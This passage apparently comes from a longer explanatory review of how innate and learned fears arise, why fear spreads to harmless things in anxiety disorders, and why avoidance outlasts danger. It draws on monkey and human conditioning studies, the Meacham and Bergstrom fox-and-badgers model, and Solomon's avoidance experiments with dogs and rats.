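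The psychologist Graham Davey raised a deeper objection in *Preparedness and phobias* (Davey, 2010; first printed in 1995), which weighs biological against cognitive explanations of why phobias concern so few things. Davey points out that the filmed monkeys were reacting to snakes, and that some monkeys, such as vervets, respond differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do too, the observers may have recognized a reaction to snakes and found it irrelevant to flowers. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such predator-specific signals in rhesus monkeys, and that finding them would strengthen the case for evolution. The second point is only partly convincing, because a built-in link between snakes and a special alarm would be innate but narrower than a readiness to fear snakes after any frightening experience. Filming monkeys that were afraid of something unrelated to snakes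 would distinguish the two explanations.

### Are prepared fears faster to learn or slower to fade?

Seligman expected people to learn prepared fears faster and lose them more slowly. Experiments on people mainly support the second prediction. In a typical study from Ohman's laboratory, volunteers saw pictures of snakes or spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers, and received an uncomfortable shock after some of them. The researchers measured the volunteers' reactions by how much their skin sweated. In two experiments published in 1976, people learned to react to both kinds of picture about equally fast, but their reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer after the shocks stopped.

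Ohman and Mineka suggest that everyone learned too quickly for a difference to appear. An experiment from 1975 fits this explanation. After one shock, people kept reacting to a picture of a snake through ten further pictures without shocks, while even five shocks did not have this effect with pictures of houses. The monkey experiments are better evidence of faster learning, because the monkeys did not learn to fear flowers or rabbits at all.

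Sweating is also an imperfect measure of fear, since people sweat when they are just attentive or excited. Heart rate is a clearer measure. After training with shocks, people's hearts tended to speed up when they saw snakes and spiders, as happens in people with animal phobias, but to slow down when they saw flowers and household objects. The heart usually slows when people pay attention, so they seem to have learned a different response to the animals than to the flowers and objects.

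Other laboratories sometimes failed to find that prepared fears last longer than other fears. Ohman and Mineka answer that most of those studies tested the theory badly. In one prominent study, the volunteers barely learned to react to any of the pictures, so there was little to extinguish. Another study used no unpleasant event. This is a reasonable defence in those cases, and they also list successes from several other laboratories, but the result they are defending came largely from Ohman's own group. In 2016, the psychologist Richard McNally still considered the evidence mixed.

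The effect also depends on the kind of harm. One team compared pictures of snakes with pictures of household objects and found no clear difference when a loud noise followed them, but a difference appeared when the team added a vibration to the noise or used a shock. The researchers suggested that people are prepared to connect snakes and spiders with injury to the skin rather than with unpleasant events in general. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and some other experiments did find an effect with noise alone.

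### Guns, outlets and other modern dangers

People in these experiments had heard about snakes all their lives, so culture might explain the results without evolution. Davey proposes instead that people expect bad things to follow snakes and spiders, and that this expectation maintains the fear. One way to test this is to compare snakes with modern objects that people also know are dangerous. If snakes still have a stronger effect, knowledge of danger can't be the whole explanation.

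Ohman and Mineka review three such experiments. In one, reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer than reactions to electrical outlets. In another, reactions to snakes lasted longer than reactions to guns, even though the unpleasant event was a loud noise, which suits guns better. In the third, a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by noise worked as well as a snake followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka argue that the pointed gun already frightened people before the training and that the noise only amplified this fear. They also accept that an object with strong cultural associations of danger could come to activate the fear module. That is probably true, but it means that no result with guns could count decisively against their theory.

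Experiments on how people judge coincidences are a better test of Davey's idea. In the original experiment, people watched 72 slides of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. Each slide was followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing, so a shock followed a third of each kind of slide. People who were already afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed those slides, but they judged the other combinations fairly accurately.

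Later versions of the experiment added damaged electrical outlets or weapons. At the start, people expected more shocks after these modern dangers, just as they did after snakes or spiders. By the end, they had stopped expecting more shocks after the modern dangers but still expected more after snakes or spiders. Even people who were very afraid of outlets lost the bias. This difference is hard to explain if expectation alone sustains the fear, because the expectations were similar at the start.

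Recent events can temporarily produce a similar bias. Students normally showed no such bias for pictures of a man holding a knife, but did when a rapist armed with a knife was at large near their campus, and again after a fatal stabbing.

The bias for snakes and spiders is weak in people who aren't already afraid of them, so it may do more to keep a phobia going than to start one. In one study, people who still had more of the bias after treatment for a spider phobia had a greater return of fear two years later.

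Some ancient dangers may also fall outside the fear module. Poisonous mushrooms have surely killed many people, but phobias of them are not a standard example, and researchers even use mushrooms as a harmless comparison for snakes. Ohman and Mineka explain that the defence against poison is an aversion to its taste. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, rats connected sickness with taste rather than with light and noise, which supports this explanation.

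### Phobias that begin without a trauma

Many people with phobias can't remember any frightening event that started them. Preparedness can account for some of these cases, because a person can learn a fear by watching someone else. A child who sees a parent panic at a spider may not remember it later, and the laboratory monkeys became afraid of snakes without ever being bitten.

A more radical explanation is that no learning took place. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray argued that certain things are frightening by nature, but that the fear appears only when a person is already anxious or aroused. In one of Ohman's early studies, the threat of a shock did increase people's reactions to pictures of snakes and spiders. But in the 1975 experiment, the increase in reactions to the snake lasted longer when the shock came straight after the snake than when it came at an unrelated time. Timing should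 not have mattered so much if the shock had only made people anxious. The monkey experiment with the crocodile also counts against Gray's explanation.

The case for fear without learning is much stronger for heights. Shang and colleagues cite studies that asked people how their fear began or followed them over time. These studies found that fear of heights mostly develops without people connecting heights to a bad experience. The behaviour of the mice is consistent with this.

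### What is innate in a phobia?

The innate part differs between phobias. For heights, it is a response that appears on first exposure and can strengthen with experience. For snakes, at least in rhesus monkeys, it is mainly a readiness to learn the fear. Species may differ, since Ohman and Mineka note that squirrel monkeys' fear of snakes seems to depend less on experience. In people, the evidence for a readiness to fear snakes and spiders is good but indirect, because no one can raise children without exposing them to pictures, stories or frightened adults.

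An innate response is not enough to produce a phobia. Shang and colleagues cite figures showing that about 30 percent of people feel some discomfort at heights, but only about 6 percent have acrophobia, a disabling fear of them. For animal phobias, Ohman and Mineka point to genetic research that found that both inherited differences and individual experiences contribute. They also suggest that a prepared fear could become a phobia after only a mildly unpleasant event, which would explain why the cause is often hard to find, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

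A built-in fear response produces false alarms even in individuals that never meet the danger. If monkeys are instead born ready to learn a fear of snakes, those that live without snakes don't develop it, but the others are unprotected until they see another monkey's fear. One misleading lesson may then be enough to create a lasting fear.

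## Why does fear spread to harmless things?

An individual that has learned to fear one thing often fears similar things too. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues recount an example in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* (2025). More than a century ago, psychologists taught a child known as "little Albert" to associate a white rat with an unpleasant noise, and he later reacted fearfully to things like a rabbit, a fur coat and cotton wool.

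Overgeneralization is the spread of fear or avoidance to harmless things that resemble a danger. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) point out that some overgeneralization is worth tolerating for the same reason as other false alarms. But it can turn one bad experience into a fear of much of daily life. For example, a person who has a panic attack in one shopping mall may become afraid of all malls.

### Measuring how far fear spreads

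Psychologists usually study how fear spreads with differential fear conditioning. The experimenter repeatedly shows a person two cues and gives a shock after one, the danger cue, but never after the other, the safety cue. The safety cue is needed for comparison because someone who is simply tense will react to both. The experimenter then adds new cues that lie between these two and measures the reaction to each. The reactions, plotted against each cue's similarity to the danger cue, form a generalization gradient. The shallower the gradient, the more the fear has spread.

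Researchers commonly measure fear in three ways. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, so researchers play bursts of noise and record the activity of the muscle under the eye. They also measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and ask people how likely they think a shock is. The blink is a reflex, while the answer about shocks is a conscious prediction, so the two measures can give different results.

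In *Overgeneralization of Conditioned Fear as a Pathogenic Marker of Panic Disorder*, Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) used ten rings on a computer screen, ranging up from 2 inches across in steps of 0.3 inches. For half of the participants, the largest ring was the danger cue and the smallest was the safety cue. The other half had the reverse. Participants first saw both of these rings six times without shocks. They then saw each of the two 12 times, and the danger ring ended with a shock to the wrist nine of those times. In the final test they saw all ten rings, and the danger ring still brought a shock half of the time so that the fear would not fade.

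The participants were 19 people with panic disorder and 19 healthy people. During the learning phase, the two groups came to startle about equally strongly at the danger ring. In the test, the healthy people's startle fell steeply as the rings became less like the danger ring, then levelled off. The patients' startle fell gradually, in nearly a straight line. The curvature of the decline differed between the groups by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

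Lissek and colleagues analysed the eight rings in between as four pairs. Patients startled significantly more at the three pairs nearest the danger ring than at the safety ring, while healthy people did so only at the nearest pair. This count makes the difference between the groups look larger than it was. At the second-nearest pair, startle rose by 0.66 standard deviations in patients and 0.37 in healthy people, and a study with 19 people per group can easily miss an effect of 0.37. The shape of the whole curve also differed between the groups, which is better evidence than the number of significant pairs.

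*Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear* (Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues, 2014) reports the same experiment with 22 people who had generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry, and 26 healthy people. Healthy people startled less at the rings nearest the danger ring than at the danger ring itself, but patients startled about equally at both. The published test statistics imply that the curvature of the two groups' gradients differed by about 0.58 standard deviations for startle and 0.90 for ratings of risk. Ten of the patients also had social anxiety disorder. When the researchers excluded them, the other 12 had a similar gradient, but their startle responses no longer differed significantly from those of the healthy people.

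### Do anxious people always generalize more?

Across many studies, people with anxiety disorders generalize fear more than healthy people, but the difference is small and often does not show up in individual studies. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) combined 16 studies, with 439 people in the anxious groups and 428 in the comparison groups. Fear spread further in the anxious groups, and the size of the difference did not vary significantly with diagnosis or method. *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022) is another meta-analysis of the same question. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the plan for a long-term study of adolescents and adults, describes the difference in both meta-analyses as modest but consistent. Publication bias may have inflated it, since researchers are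 more likely to publish a study that finds a difference.

One of the studies that found no extra spread tested children. Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*, compared 39 anxious patients with 40 healthy children, all aged 10 to 17. The children saw photographs of two women with neutral expressions, one of which was followed by a loud scream, and were tested with four blends of the two faces. The anxious children found all the faces, including the safe one, more arousing and less pleasant, and they expected the scream more often. But their gradients had the same shape as those of the healthy children, which means their fear was higher overall but did not spread more widely from the dangerous face.

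Reinhard and colleagues suggest that the anxious children may have given higher ratings partly because the faces themselves made them uneasy, since almost half of them had social anxiety disorder. The study's conclusions about generalization were based on ratings alone. Relying on ratings can't fully explain why it found no difference in shape, because Lissek and colleagues did find one in adults' ratings.

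Sobania, Härpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Are Fear Learning Processes Altered in Obsessive‐Compulsive Disorder*, tested 156 people, divided about equally among groups with obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety disorder or specific phobia and a control group. The three patient groups did not generalize more than the controls, as the researchers had predicted they would. But people with more anxious arousal, a set of symptoms that includes the bodily signs of anxiety, expected a shock more strongly when they saw the shape most similar to the danger cue, whatever their diagnosis.

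Sobania and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no overgeneralization in people with specific phobias. A person can therefore have an intense fear of spiders without a general tendency to spread fear. For social anxiety, the results may depend on the kind of threat, because an insult is closer to what these patients fear than a shock or a scream. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, used an angry face with contemptuous comments instead of a shock, and reported overgeneralization among 26 patients compared with 25 healthy people.

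### Wider fear or more fear overall?

The children's results raise the possibility that researchers have sometimes mistaken strong fear for fear that spreads widely. In *Individual differences in human fear generalization*, Stegmann, Schiele and colleagues (2019) put 1,175 healthy people through a similar experiment with faces and a scream. A computer then sorted them into five groups by how arousing they found each face. The groups differed in how steeply their gradients fell, but much more in their average arousal. The differences in average arousal had already appeared during the learning phase, before anyone saw the blended faces. They also matched people's scores on anxiety questionnaires more closely than the shape of the gradient did. The sorting method partly favoured differences in average arousal, because high overall arousal raises all six ratings it used.

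In 2025, Stegmann and colleagues compared five ways of turning a person's gradient into a single score. None of the scores was related to anxiety traits, either in the same large sample or in another of 256 healthy people. The scores were also unreliable, since the two halves of the test agreed only moderately for ratings and poorly for skin conductance. These results suggest that a single person's gradient is too noisy to predict whether that person will become anxious, though they don't rule out a difference between patients and healthy people.

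The usual statistical methods add to the uncertainty. Vanbrabant, Boddez and colleagues (2015), in *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients*, simulated experiments in which a personality trait had a moderate effect on the gradient. With 38 people per experiment, a standard analysis detected the effect only 33 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a more flexible method. Without a common correction, the standard analysis also found an effect in 11 percent of experiments where none existed, instead of the intended 5 percent. A small study's failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and any difference it does find needs to be replicated.

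How researchers process the data can also hide differences in the overall level of fear. In the panic study, Lissek and colleagues scored each startle response against that person's own average, which removes those differences and leaves only the shape. They did not adjust the risk ratings this way. Patients' ratings were 0.70 standard deviations higher overall and fell less between the danger ring and its neighbours. So the extra fear in panic disorder probably includes some real spread, at least in adults.

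### Failing to notice a difference

A person might fear a harmless ring because they mistake it for the dangerous one. The rings appear one at a time, so people have to compare each ring with their memory of the others, and a poor memory would cause the same mistake as poor eyesight. In *Generalization of Conditioned Contextual Anxiety and the Modulatory Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity*, Andreatta, Neueder and colleagues (2020) suggest that anxious patients may fear a wider range of cues because they are less able to tell them apart.

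Alternatively, a person may notice the difference and still treat both cues as dangerous. An experiment with healthy people supports this evaluative explanation. Norrholm, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, followed a 500 Hz tone with a blast of air to the throat, but never a 4,000 Hz tone. The next day, the 43 participants expected the blast significantly less after every other tone than after the 500 Hz one, so they could tell the tones apart. Yet their startle responses to the nearest tones, at 250 and 1,000 Hz, did not differ significantly from their response to the 500 Hz tone. With only three presentations of each tone, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

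When Norrholm and colleagues repeated the experiment with 34 people and a danger tone of 4,000 Hz, startle did not spread to the tones at 2,000 and 8,000 Hz. These were also one octave from the danger tone, but the gaps in frequency were much larger. Fear therefore doesn't always spread to the next tone in a series.

*Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* (Kaczkurkin and Lissek, 2013) provides some indirect evidence for the evaluative explanation. The researchers gave the ring test to 59 students and found no difference between those with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms and those with few. But when they divided the students by a questionnaire about overestimating threats, startle dropped less between the danger ring and its neighbours in the 32 students with high scores. A habit of judging things to be dangerous may matter more than the symptoms that often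 accompany it. However, they did not separately test how well the students could tell the rings apart.

Response times in the generalized anxiety study fit either explanation. Healthy people took longer to rate the risk of the rings nearest the danger ring than to rate the danger ring itself, which suggests they were unsure. Patients rated both about equally fast. They may have mistaken the neighbouring rings for the danger ring, or they may have recognized the difference and been confident that the neighbouring rings were dangerous too.

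A better test would measure perception and fear together. After each ring, the experimenter could ask whether it was the danger ring. If people startled strongly at harmless rings only when they wrongly answered yes, the error would be in perception or memory. If they correctly answered no and still startled, the error would be in how they judged the danger. The experimenter could also replace the shock with a money reward. People who confuse the rings should still confuse them, while people who only overestimate danger should not.

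The experimenter could also make the shock stronger. If the evaluative explanation is right, fear should then spread to more rings, even if people can still tell the rings apart as well as before. The experimenter would have to measure that ability before and after the shocks, because a frightening experience might change it.

*Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that people avoided harmless cues less after they practiced telling cues apart, which makes such practice a possible remedy for overgeneralization. The result suggests that perception contributes to the spread of fear, although the practice may also teach people which cues are safe.

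### Fear that spreads by meaning or place

Neither explanation requires a feared thing to look or sound like the original danger. Fear can also spread through meaning. Lissek and colleagues give the example of a person who worries that a relative will get cancer and becomes anxious on seeing a doctor on television or the health section of a newspaper. Experiments have also found fear spreading within categories, such as living things.

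To tell whether fear spreads through appearance or meaning, an experimenter needs cues that share only one of these with the original threat. For example, the experimenter could pair shocks with a picture of a stick insect, then test a twig, which looks similar, and a beetle, which looks different but is also an insect. More fear of the twig would suggest that appearance matters more than category, and more fear of the beetle would suggest the reverse.

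Fear can also attach to a place. In earlier experiments that Andreatta and colleagues describe, healthy people explored two virtual offices and received shocks at unpredictable times in one of them. They then entered a new office with half of its furniture from each. They rated the mixed office as negatively as the dangerous one, but startled no more than they did in the safe one. Another group found a similar pattern with pictures of one forest in different seasons. Expectations of shock spread, but startle did not.

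With the tones, startle had spread to cues that people did not expect to be dangerous. Fear can therefore spread in a person's reflexes without spreading in their expectations, or the reverse, so a study that measures only one can miss spread in the other.

### Too much fear or too little safety?

A person may fear a ring halfway between the danger ring and the safety ring because their fear of the danger ring spread too far, or because they learned too little from the safety ring. In *Trait anxiety and fear generalization*, Lee, Dang and Collins (2026) ask which explanation applies to generally anxious people.

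There is good evidence that anxious people have trouble treating safe cues as safe. *Fear and Safety Learning in Anxiety- and Stress-Related Disorders*, a recent meta-analysis, covers how people learn and unlearn fear rather than how it spreads to new cues. Sobania and colleagues summarize it as showing that patients react more strongly than healthy people to the safety cue, both during learning and after the shocks stop. The panic patients fit this pattern. After the learning phase, they rated the risk of the safety ring at 1.60 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.15 for healthy people, but they rated the danger ring slightly lower than healthy people did.

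The ring experiment can't distinguish excessive spread of fear from weak learning about safety, because all the test rings lie between the danger cue and the safety cue. Adding cues on the far side of the danger cue, as Norrholm and colleagues did with their 250 Hz tone, would help. If patients feared an unusually wide range of cues on both sides, excessive spread would be the more likely explanation, but if the range was unusually wide only on the side of the safety cue, weak learning about safety would be more likely.

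### How a stronger aversion widens avoidance

An animal should avoid a wider range of things when the harm is greater, even if it knows exactly how danger varies. The following calculation is only an illustration.

Suppose an animal has a fear of one thing, innate or learned, and meets other things that differ from it by various distances x. The danger it expects from each is

exp(−x²/2σ²),

which equals 1 for the original danger and falls along a bell-shaped curve as x grows. The width of the curve, σ, is larger when the animal has blurrier perception and finds it harder to tell things apart. If H is the harm that avoidance would prevent and B is the benefit the animal gives up by avoiding, it should stay away whenever

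exp(−x²/2σ²) × H > B.

This is the impala's rule for running from a noise, with the probability of danger now depending on resemblance. Solving for x gives the distance out to which the animal avoids things:

x = σ√(2 ln(H/B)).

| Harm relative to benefit (H/B) | Avoidance extends to | With twice the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 4.3σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 6.1σ |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 7.4σ |

A stronger aversion widens avoidance even when the animal's perception stays the same, but blur has a much larger effect. Making the harm 100 times as great, from a ratio of 10 to 1,000, widens avoidance by 73 percent, while doubling the blur widens it by 100 percent. The ratio would have to rise from 10 to 10,000 to have the same effect as doubling the blur. The same would be true of an artificial agent with this kind of fear threshold.

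Things usually differ in more than one way, such as size and colour. With two such dimensions, the animal avoids everything inside a circle. The circle's area triples as the ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, and it quadruples when the blur doubles.

These effects are small because the bell-shaped curve falls very quickly at a distance. If expected danger instead fell as exp(−x/σ), avoidance would extend to 2.3σ, 4.6σ and 6.9σ for the same three ratios, so the harm would matter more.

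Expecting a little danger everywhere can have an even larger effect. Suppose expected danger on the original curve never falls below 5 percent, however little a thing resembles the original threat. With a ratio of 10, avoidance widens only from 2.1σ to 2.4σ. With a ratio of 100, the animal should avoid anything with an expected danger above 1 percent, so it avoids everything. The anxious children in Reinhard and colleagues' experiment expected the scream more than healthy children did, whichever face they saw. If they also expect more danger in daily life, they could avoid many more harmless things than other children, even though their gradients have a normal shape.

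## Why does avoidance outlast the danger?

How widely a fear spreads would matter less if experience soon corrected it. Often experience can't, because an animal that avoids something harmless never finds out that it is harmless. Its excessive caution can therefore last, whereas an animal that is too bold tends to correct its mistake because it keeps approaching and soon meets the danger.

In 2001, the organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March showed that learners who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly tend to become biased against risky or unfamiliar options. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. An artificial agent can similarly lose evidence if a constant fear bias keeps it out of part of a maze, or if its training ignores successful episodes.

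### The fox and the badgers

Meacham and Bergstrom calculated how often early bad luck would mislead an animal that learns as well as possible. Their example is a fox that comes across burrows one at a time and can dig or walk past. The fox gains 1 point for finding a rabbit, loses 1 point for finding a badger, and gets nothing for walking past. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good world and three quarters in a bad one, and rabbits occupy the rest. Digging therefore gains half a point on average in the good world and loses half a point in the bad one.

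The fox knows these figures and knows that the two worlds are equally likely, but it doesn't know which one it lives in. Badgers injure the fox without killing it. At each step the fox has a 5 percent chance of dying from other causes, which has the same effect on its choices as a discount factor of 0.95.

A badger is three times as likely in the bad world as in the good one, so each badger triples the odds that the world is bad. Each rabbit divides those odds by three. Starting from even odds,

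odds that the world is bad = 3^(badgers found − rabbits found).

When badgers lead by one, the odds that the world is bad are 3 to 1, so the fox should be 75 percent sure that it is. When they lead by two, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

The best rule is to quit at a lead of two. At a lead of one, digging the next burrow loses a quarter of a point on average, but if the world is good, the fox can keep hunting rabbits for the rest of its life. Counting those later rabbits, continuing to dig gains about 1.06 points. At a lead of two, the good world is so unlikely that digging once more loses about 0.1 points on average, even counting later rabbits. The fox then quits for good, because it learns nothing by walking past burrows.

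How many foxes in the good world will quit by mistake? Let x be the chance that badgers ever take a lead of one. They take it immediately if the first burrow holds a badger, which has a chance of 1/4. If it holds a rabbit instead, badgers have to gain one to draw level and then one more, which has a chance of x². This gives

x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²,

and the solution that applies here is x = 1/3. To lead by two, badgers must gain one twice, so the chance is (1/3)² = 1/9, or 11.1 percent. Meacham and Bergstrom report the same share of foxes wrongly believing that the good world is bad after 20 burrows. More than half of these foxes simply found badgers in their first two burrows.

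In the bad world, only 0.2 percent of foxes wrongly believe that the world is good after 20 burrows. A fox that happens to find rabbits in its first few burrows keeps digging and soon meets enough badgers to correct its belief.

### Why a more hopeful fox would do worse

Nearly all the lasting mistakes are overcautious, so foxes might do better if they were slower to give up. The table shows the average number of points a fox collects over its life under three rules.

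| Quit when badgers lead by | Points in the good world | Points in the bad world | Average | Foxes in the good world that wrongly quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 | 33% |
| 2 | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 | 4% |

Waiting for a lead of three gains 0.64 points in the good world and loses 0.75 in the bad one. The longer wait helps a few unlucky foxes in the good world, but it makes nearly every fox in the bad world meet more badgers. Meacham and Bergstrom conclude that under natural selection, the optimal rule would replace any rule that made foxes more hopeful.

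In this example, though, quitting at a lead of three does less than 2 percent worse on average than the optimal rule and leaves only a third as many foxes wrongly pessimistic. Someone who cared about the unlucky foxes as well as the average might reasonably choose it.

The number of wrongly pessimistic foxes also depends on how long foxes live. If the chance of dying at each step were 1 percent instead of 5, information would be useful for longer, and the best rule would be to quit at a lead of four. Only about 1 in 81 foxes in the good world would then give up by mistake. Meacham and Bergstrom found an overcautious minority under a range of assumptions, but the 11.1 percent is not an estimate of how many people should have anxiety disorders. The actual share is uncertain. Bergstrom and Meacham (2016), in *Depression and anxiety*, put lifetime prevalence in the United States at 30 percent,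 twice the common worldwide estimate.

In this model, an innate aversion would be a starting belief that the world is probably bad. A fox born 75 percent sure that the world is bad would quit after a single badger if it had found no rabbits, and a third of such foxes would eventually quit in the good world. A fox born 90 percent sure would never dig, so no experience could correct its belief.

### When the fox can listen first

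Meacham and Bergstrom then let the fox listen at each burrow before deciding. Badgers occupy a fifth of the burrows in both worlds, and finding one now loses the fox 19 points. Rabbits are equally quiet in both worlds. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good world but only slightly louder in the bad one, so they are easier to detect in the good world.

The best policy is to dig when a burrow is nearly silent and walk away when it is very noisy, whatever the fox believes about the world. At noise levels in between, the decision depends on whether the fox thinks the world is good or bad. A fox that digs despite a moderate noise and meets a badger may avoid moderate noises afterwards, even if they usually come from rabbits. After 20 burrows, 8.8 percent of foxes in the good world wrongly think it is bad, while 4.5 percent of those in the bad world make the opposite mistake.

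These foxes don't get stuck forever, because they learn a little about the world from the noises even when they don't dig. But a fox that happens to hear a run of noises typical of the bad world can become overcautious without ever meeting a badger. And if badgers died out, a fox would no longer hear the loud noises typical of the good world, and might conclude that badgers were still around but hard to hear.

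Some anxiety also helps to bring about what a person fears. Meacham and Bergstrom give the example of a student who has failed several tests, becomes anxious and does worse on the next one as a result. Neither version of the model includes this effect, because the fox's fear doesn't change whether a burrow contains a badger.

### What if conditions can improve?

The fox's world never changes, so once it has good reason to quit, it has no reason to check again. *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar learner in a world that does change. At each step, the learner can try for a reward or rest. Trying succeeds 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 20 percent in bad ones. A success gains a point, a failure loses one, and resting scores zero. Conditions switch either often (a 40 percent chance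 at each step) or rarely (a 1 percent chance), and the learner has to work out which.

The best policy is to rest after enough failures and try again later, because conditions may have improved. Even so, when conditions are good and rarely change, 9 percent of learners that follow this policy are resting at any moment. When conditions are good but change often, 32 percent are. Most of the resting learners have only recently entered good conditions. Changing conditions slow their recovery, but nearly all of them resume trying if the good conditions last.

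Trimmer and colleagues propose this as a partial explanation of depression, though their model represents only inactivity, not low mood. They also found that early success can prolong the inactivity. After a few failures, a learner rests longer if it had previously succeeded 20 times in a row than if it had succeeded five times. From the longer run, it infers that conditions rarely change, so when they turn bad, it expects them to stay bad. This result depends on assuming that good conditions end as readily as bad ones. Otherwise, 20 successes might be a sign that the world is generally favourable.

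Learners that expect someone to make them try are also more reluctant to try on their own, since they would then get the information anyway. After many failures, a learner that never expects to be made to try rests for at most 13 steps before trying again, while one that expects it half the time rests for up to 44 if nobody makes it try.

### Dogs that kept jumping

The fox avoids badgers by doing nothing, which psychologists call passive avoidance. In active avoidance, an animal has to act to prevent harm. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, describe a classic experiment by the psychologist Richard Solomon and his colleagues. Dogs learned to jump over a barrier at a warning signal to avoid an electric shock. The experimenters then switched off the shocks but kept giving the signal, and the dogs continued to jump long afterwards. No shock followed their jumps,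 just as when jumping had prevented one.

Such avoidance can eventually fade. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave them a way to escape and, at the same time, switched off the shocks. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents got faster at avoiding shocks that no longer came. They continued for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. They couldn't learn that the shocks had stopped while they escaped promptly, but an occasional late escape may have shown them.

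Solomon (1964) explains in *Punishment* that if an animal learned a response to avoid shocks, shocking it for that response generally makes the response stronger at first. In one experiment he describes, rats learned to run to avoid either a shock or a loud horn. The experimenter later punished their running, using the event they had learned to avoid for some rats and the other event for the rest. The rats punished with the other event stopped running sooner. Solomon found this puzzling, but one possible reason is that rats take a familiar punishment as proof that the original danger is still there.

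Passive avoidance can last until the animal dies. In preliminary observations, researchers in Solomon's laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but when only horsemeat was available, they starved to death rather than eat it.

### Two-factor theory

When a dog jumps to avoid a shock and nothing happens afterwards, it is hard to say what rewarded the jump. *Safety out of control* points out that the absence of a shock is a strange kind of reward, because shocks are absent almost all the time. Many mid-twentieth-century psychologists also refused to explain behaviour by an event that had not yet happened.

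The psychologist Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory avoids this problem. In this theory, Pavlovian learning makes the warning signal frightening. The dog then learns to jump because jumping gets it away from the signal or switches it off, and the drop in fear is rewarding. Preventing the shock is only a by-product. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that these ideas still guide research on avoidance.

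Solomon's dogs kept jumping at the signal after it had come many times without a shock. If fear drives the jumping, they should have stopped once the signal no longer frightened them, so Krypotos and colleagues treat the dogs as evidence against that theory. The evidence is not decisive, because a dog that jumped promptly never stayed long enough to learn that the signal was harmless, and its fear could have survived. Fear did return when the experimenters prevented the dogs from jumping.

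Other results are harder for the theory to explain. Rats learn to avoid shocks even without a warning signal. In an example from *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, a rat receives a shock unless it jumps within 20 seconds of its last jump. The theory can account for this if the passage of time becomes frightening and so acts as a warning. But animals also learn to jump when a warning signal continues after the jump, so the signal's ending can't be what rewards them. Something else that follows the jump, such as a change in the animal's surroundings or bodily sensations, may come to signal safety.

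An experiment by Krypotos's group suggests that some avoidance needs no reward. People saw pictures of two objects and received shocks after one of them. The experimenters then removed the electrodes and had them symbolically approach or avoid the pictures. People were quicker to avoid the object that had preceded shocks and approach the other than to do the reverse. Their responses had no effect on what happened, so the tendency was Pavlovian rather than instrumental.

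The psychologist Robert Bolles argued that a frightened animal starts with innate defences such as running, freezing or fighting, and only has to learn what predicts danger. This explains why rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running than by moving their tails. But they can learn, more slowly, to avoid a shock by rearing up, which is not a natural defence, so the results of an action must matter as well.

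### Expectations that never get tested

Martin Seligman, who proposed the theory of preparedness, offered a different explanation with James Johnston. In their account, a trained dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. After the experimenter switches the shocks off, every jump confirms that jumping is safe, but the dog never finds out that staying is now safe too. It can keep jumping without being afraid, and it is in the same position as a fox that walks past burrows.

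Seligman and Johnston did not explain how fear relates to these expectations. The psychologist Peter Lovibond later proposed that expecting harm causes fear. A dog that can jump expects no harm and can be calm, but it becomes afraid again if a barrier blocks its way.

The theory predicts that avoidance will weaken if the animal has to stay through the signal and learns that nothing happens. Experiments with animals and people support this, and it is also why therapists often expose people to a feared situation while preventing them from avoiding it. People who keep protecting themselves when the danger is absent continue to avoid the signal later.

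A person can enter a feared situation without testing the belief behind the fear. Krypotos and colleagues describe people who fear having a panic attack on a plane but can fly if they carry medication. When no attack comes, they may credit the pills, so the flight does little to convince them that they could fly without them.

Expectations don't fully explain avoidance either, because they don't account for the difference between running and moving a tail, or for the avoidance that remained after the experimenters removed the electrodes. Krypotos and colleagues therefore combine the theories, proposing that Pavlovian learning creates a tendency to avoid, and that the absence of the expected shock, the drop in fear and signals of safety can all help to maintain it. The combined theory covers more of the evidence, but its many sources of reward also make it harder to refute. The researchers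 add that avoidance repeated for years may become a habit, which tends to fade more slowly than an action chosen for its results.

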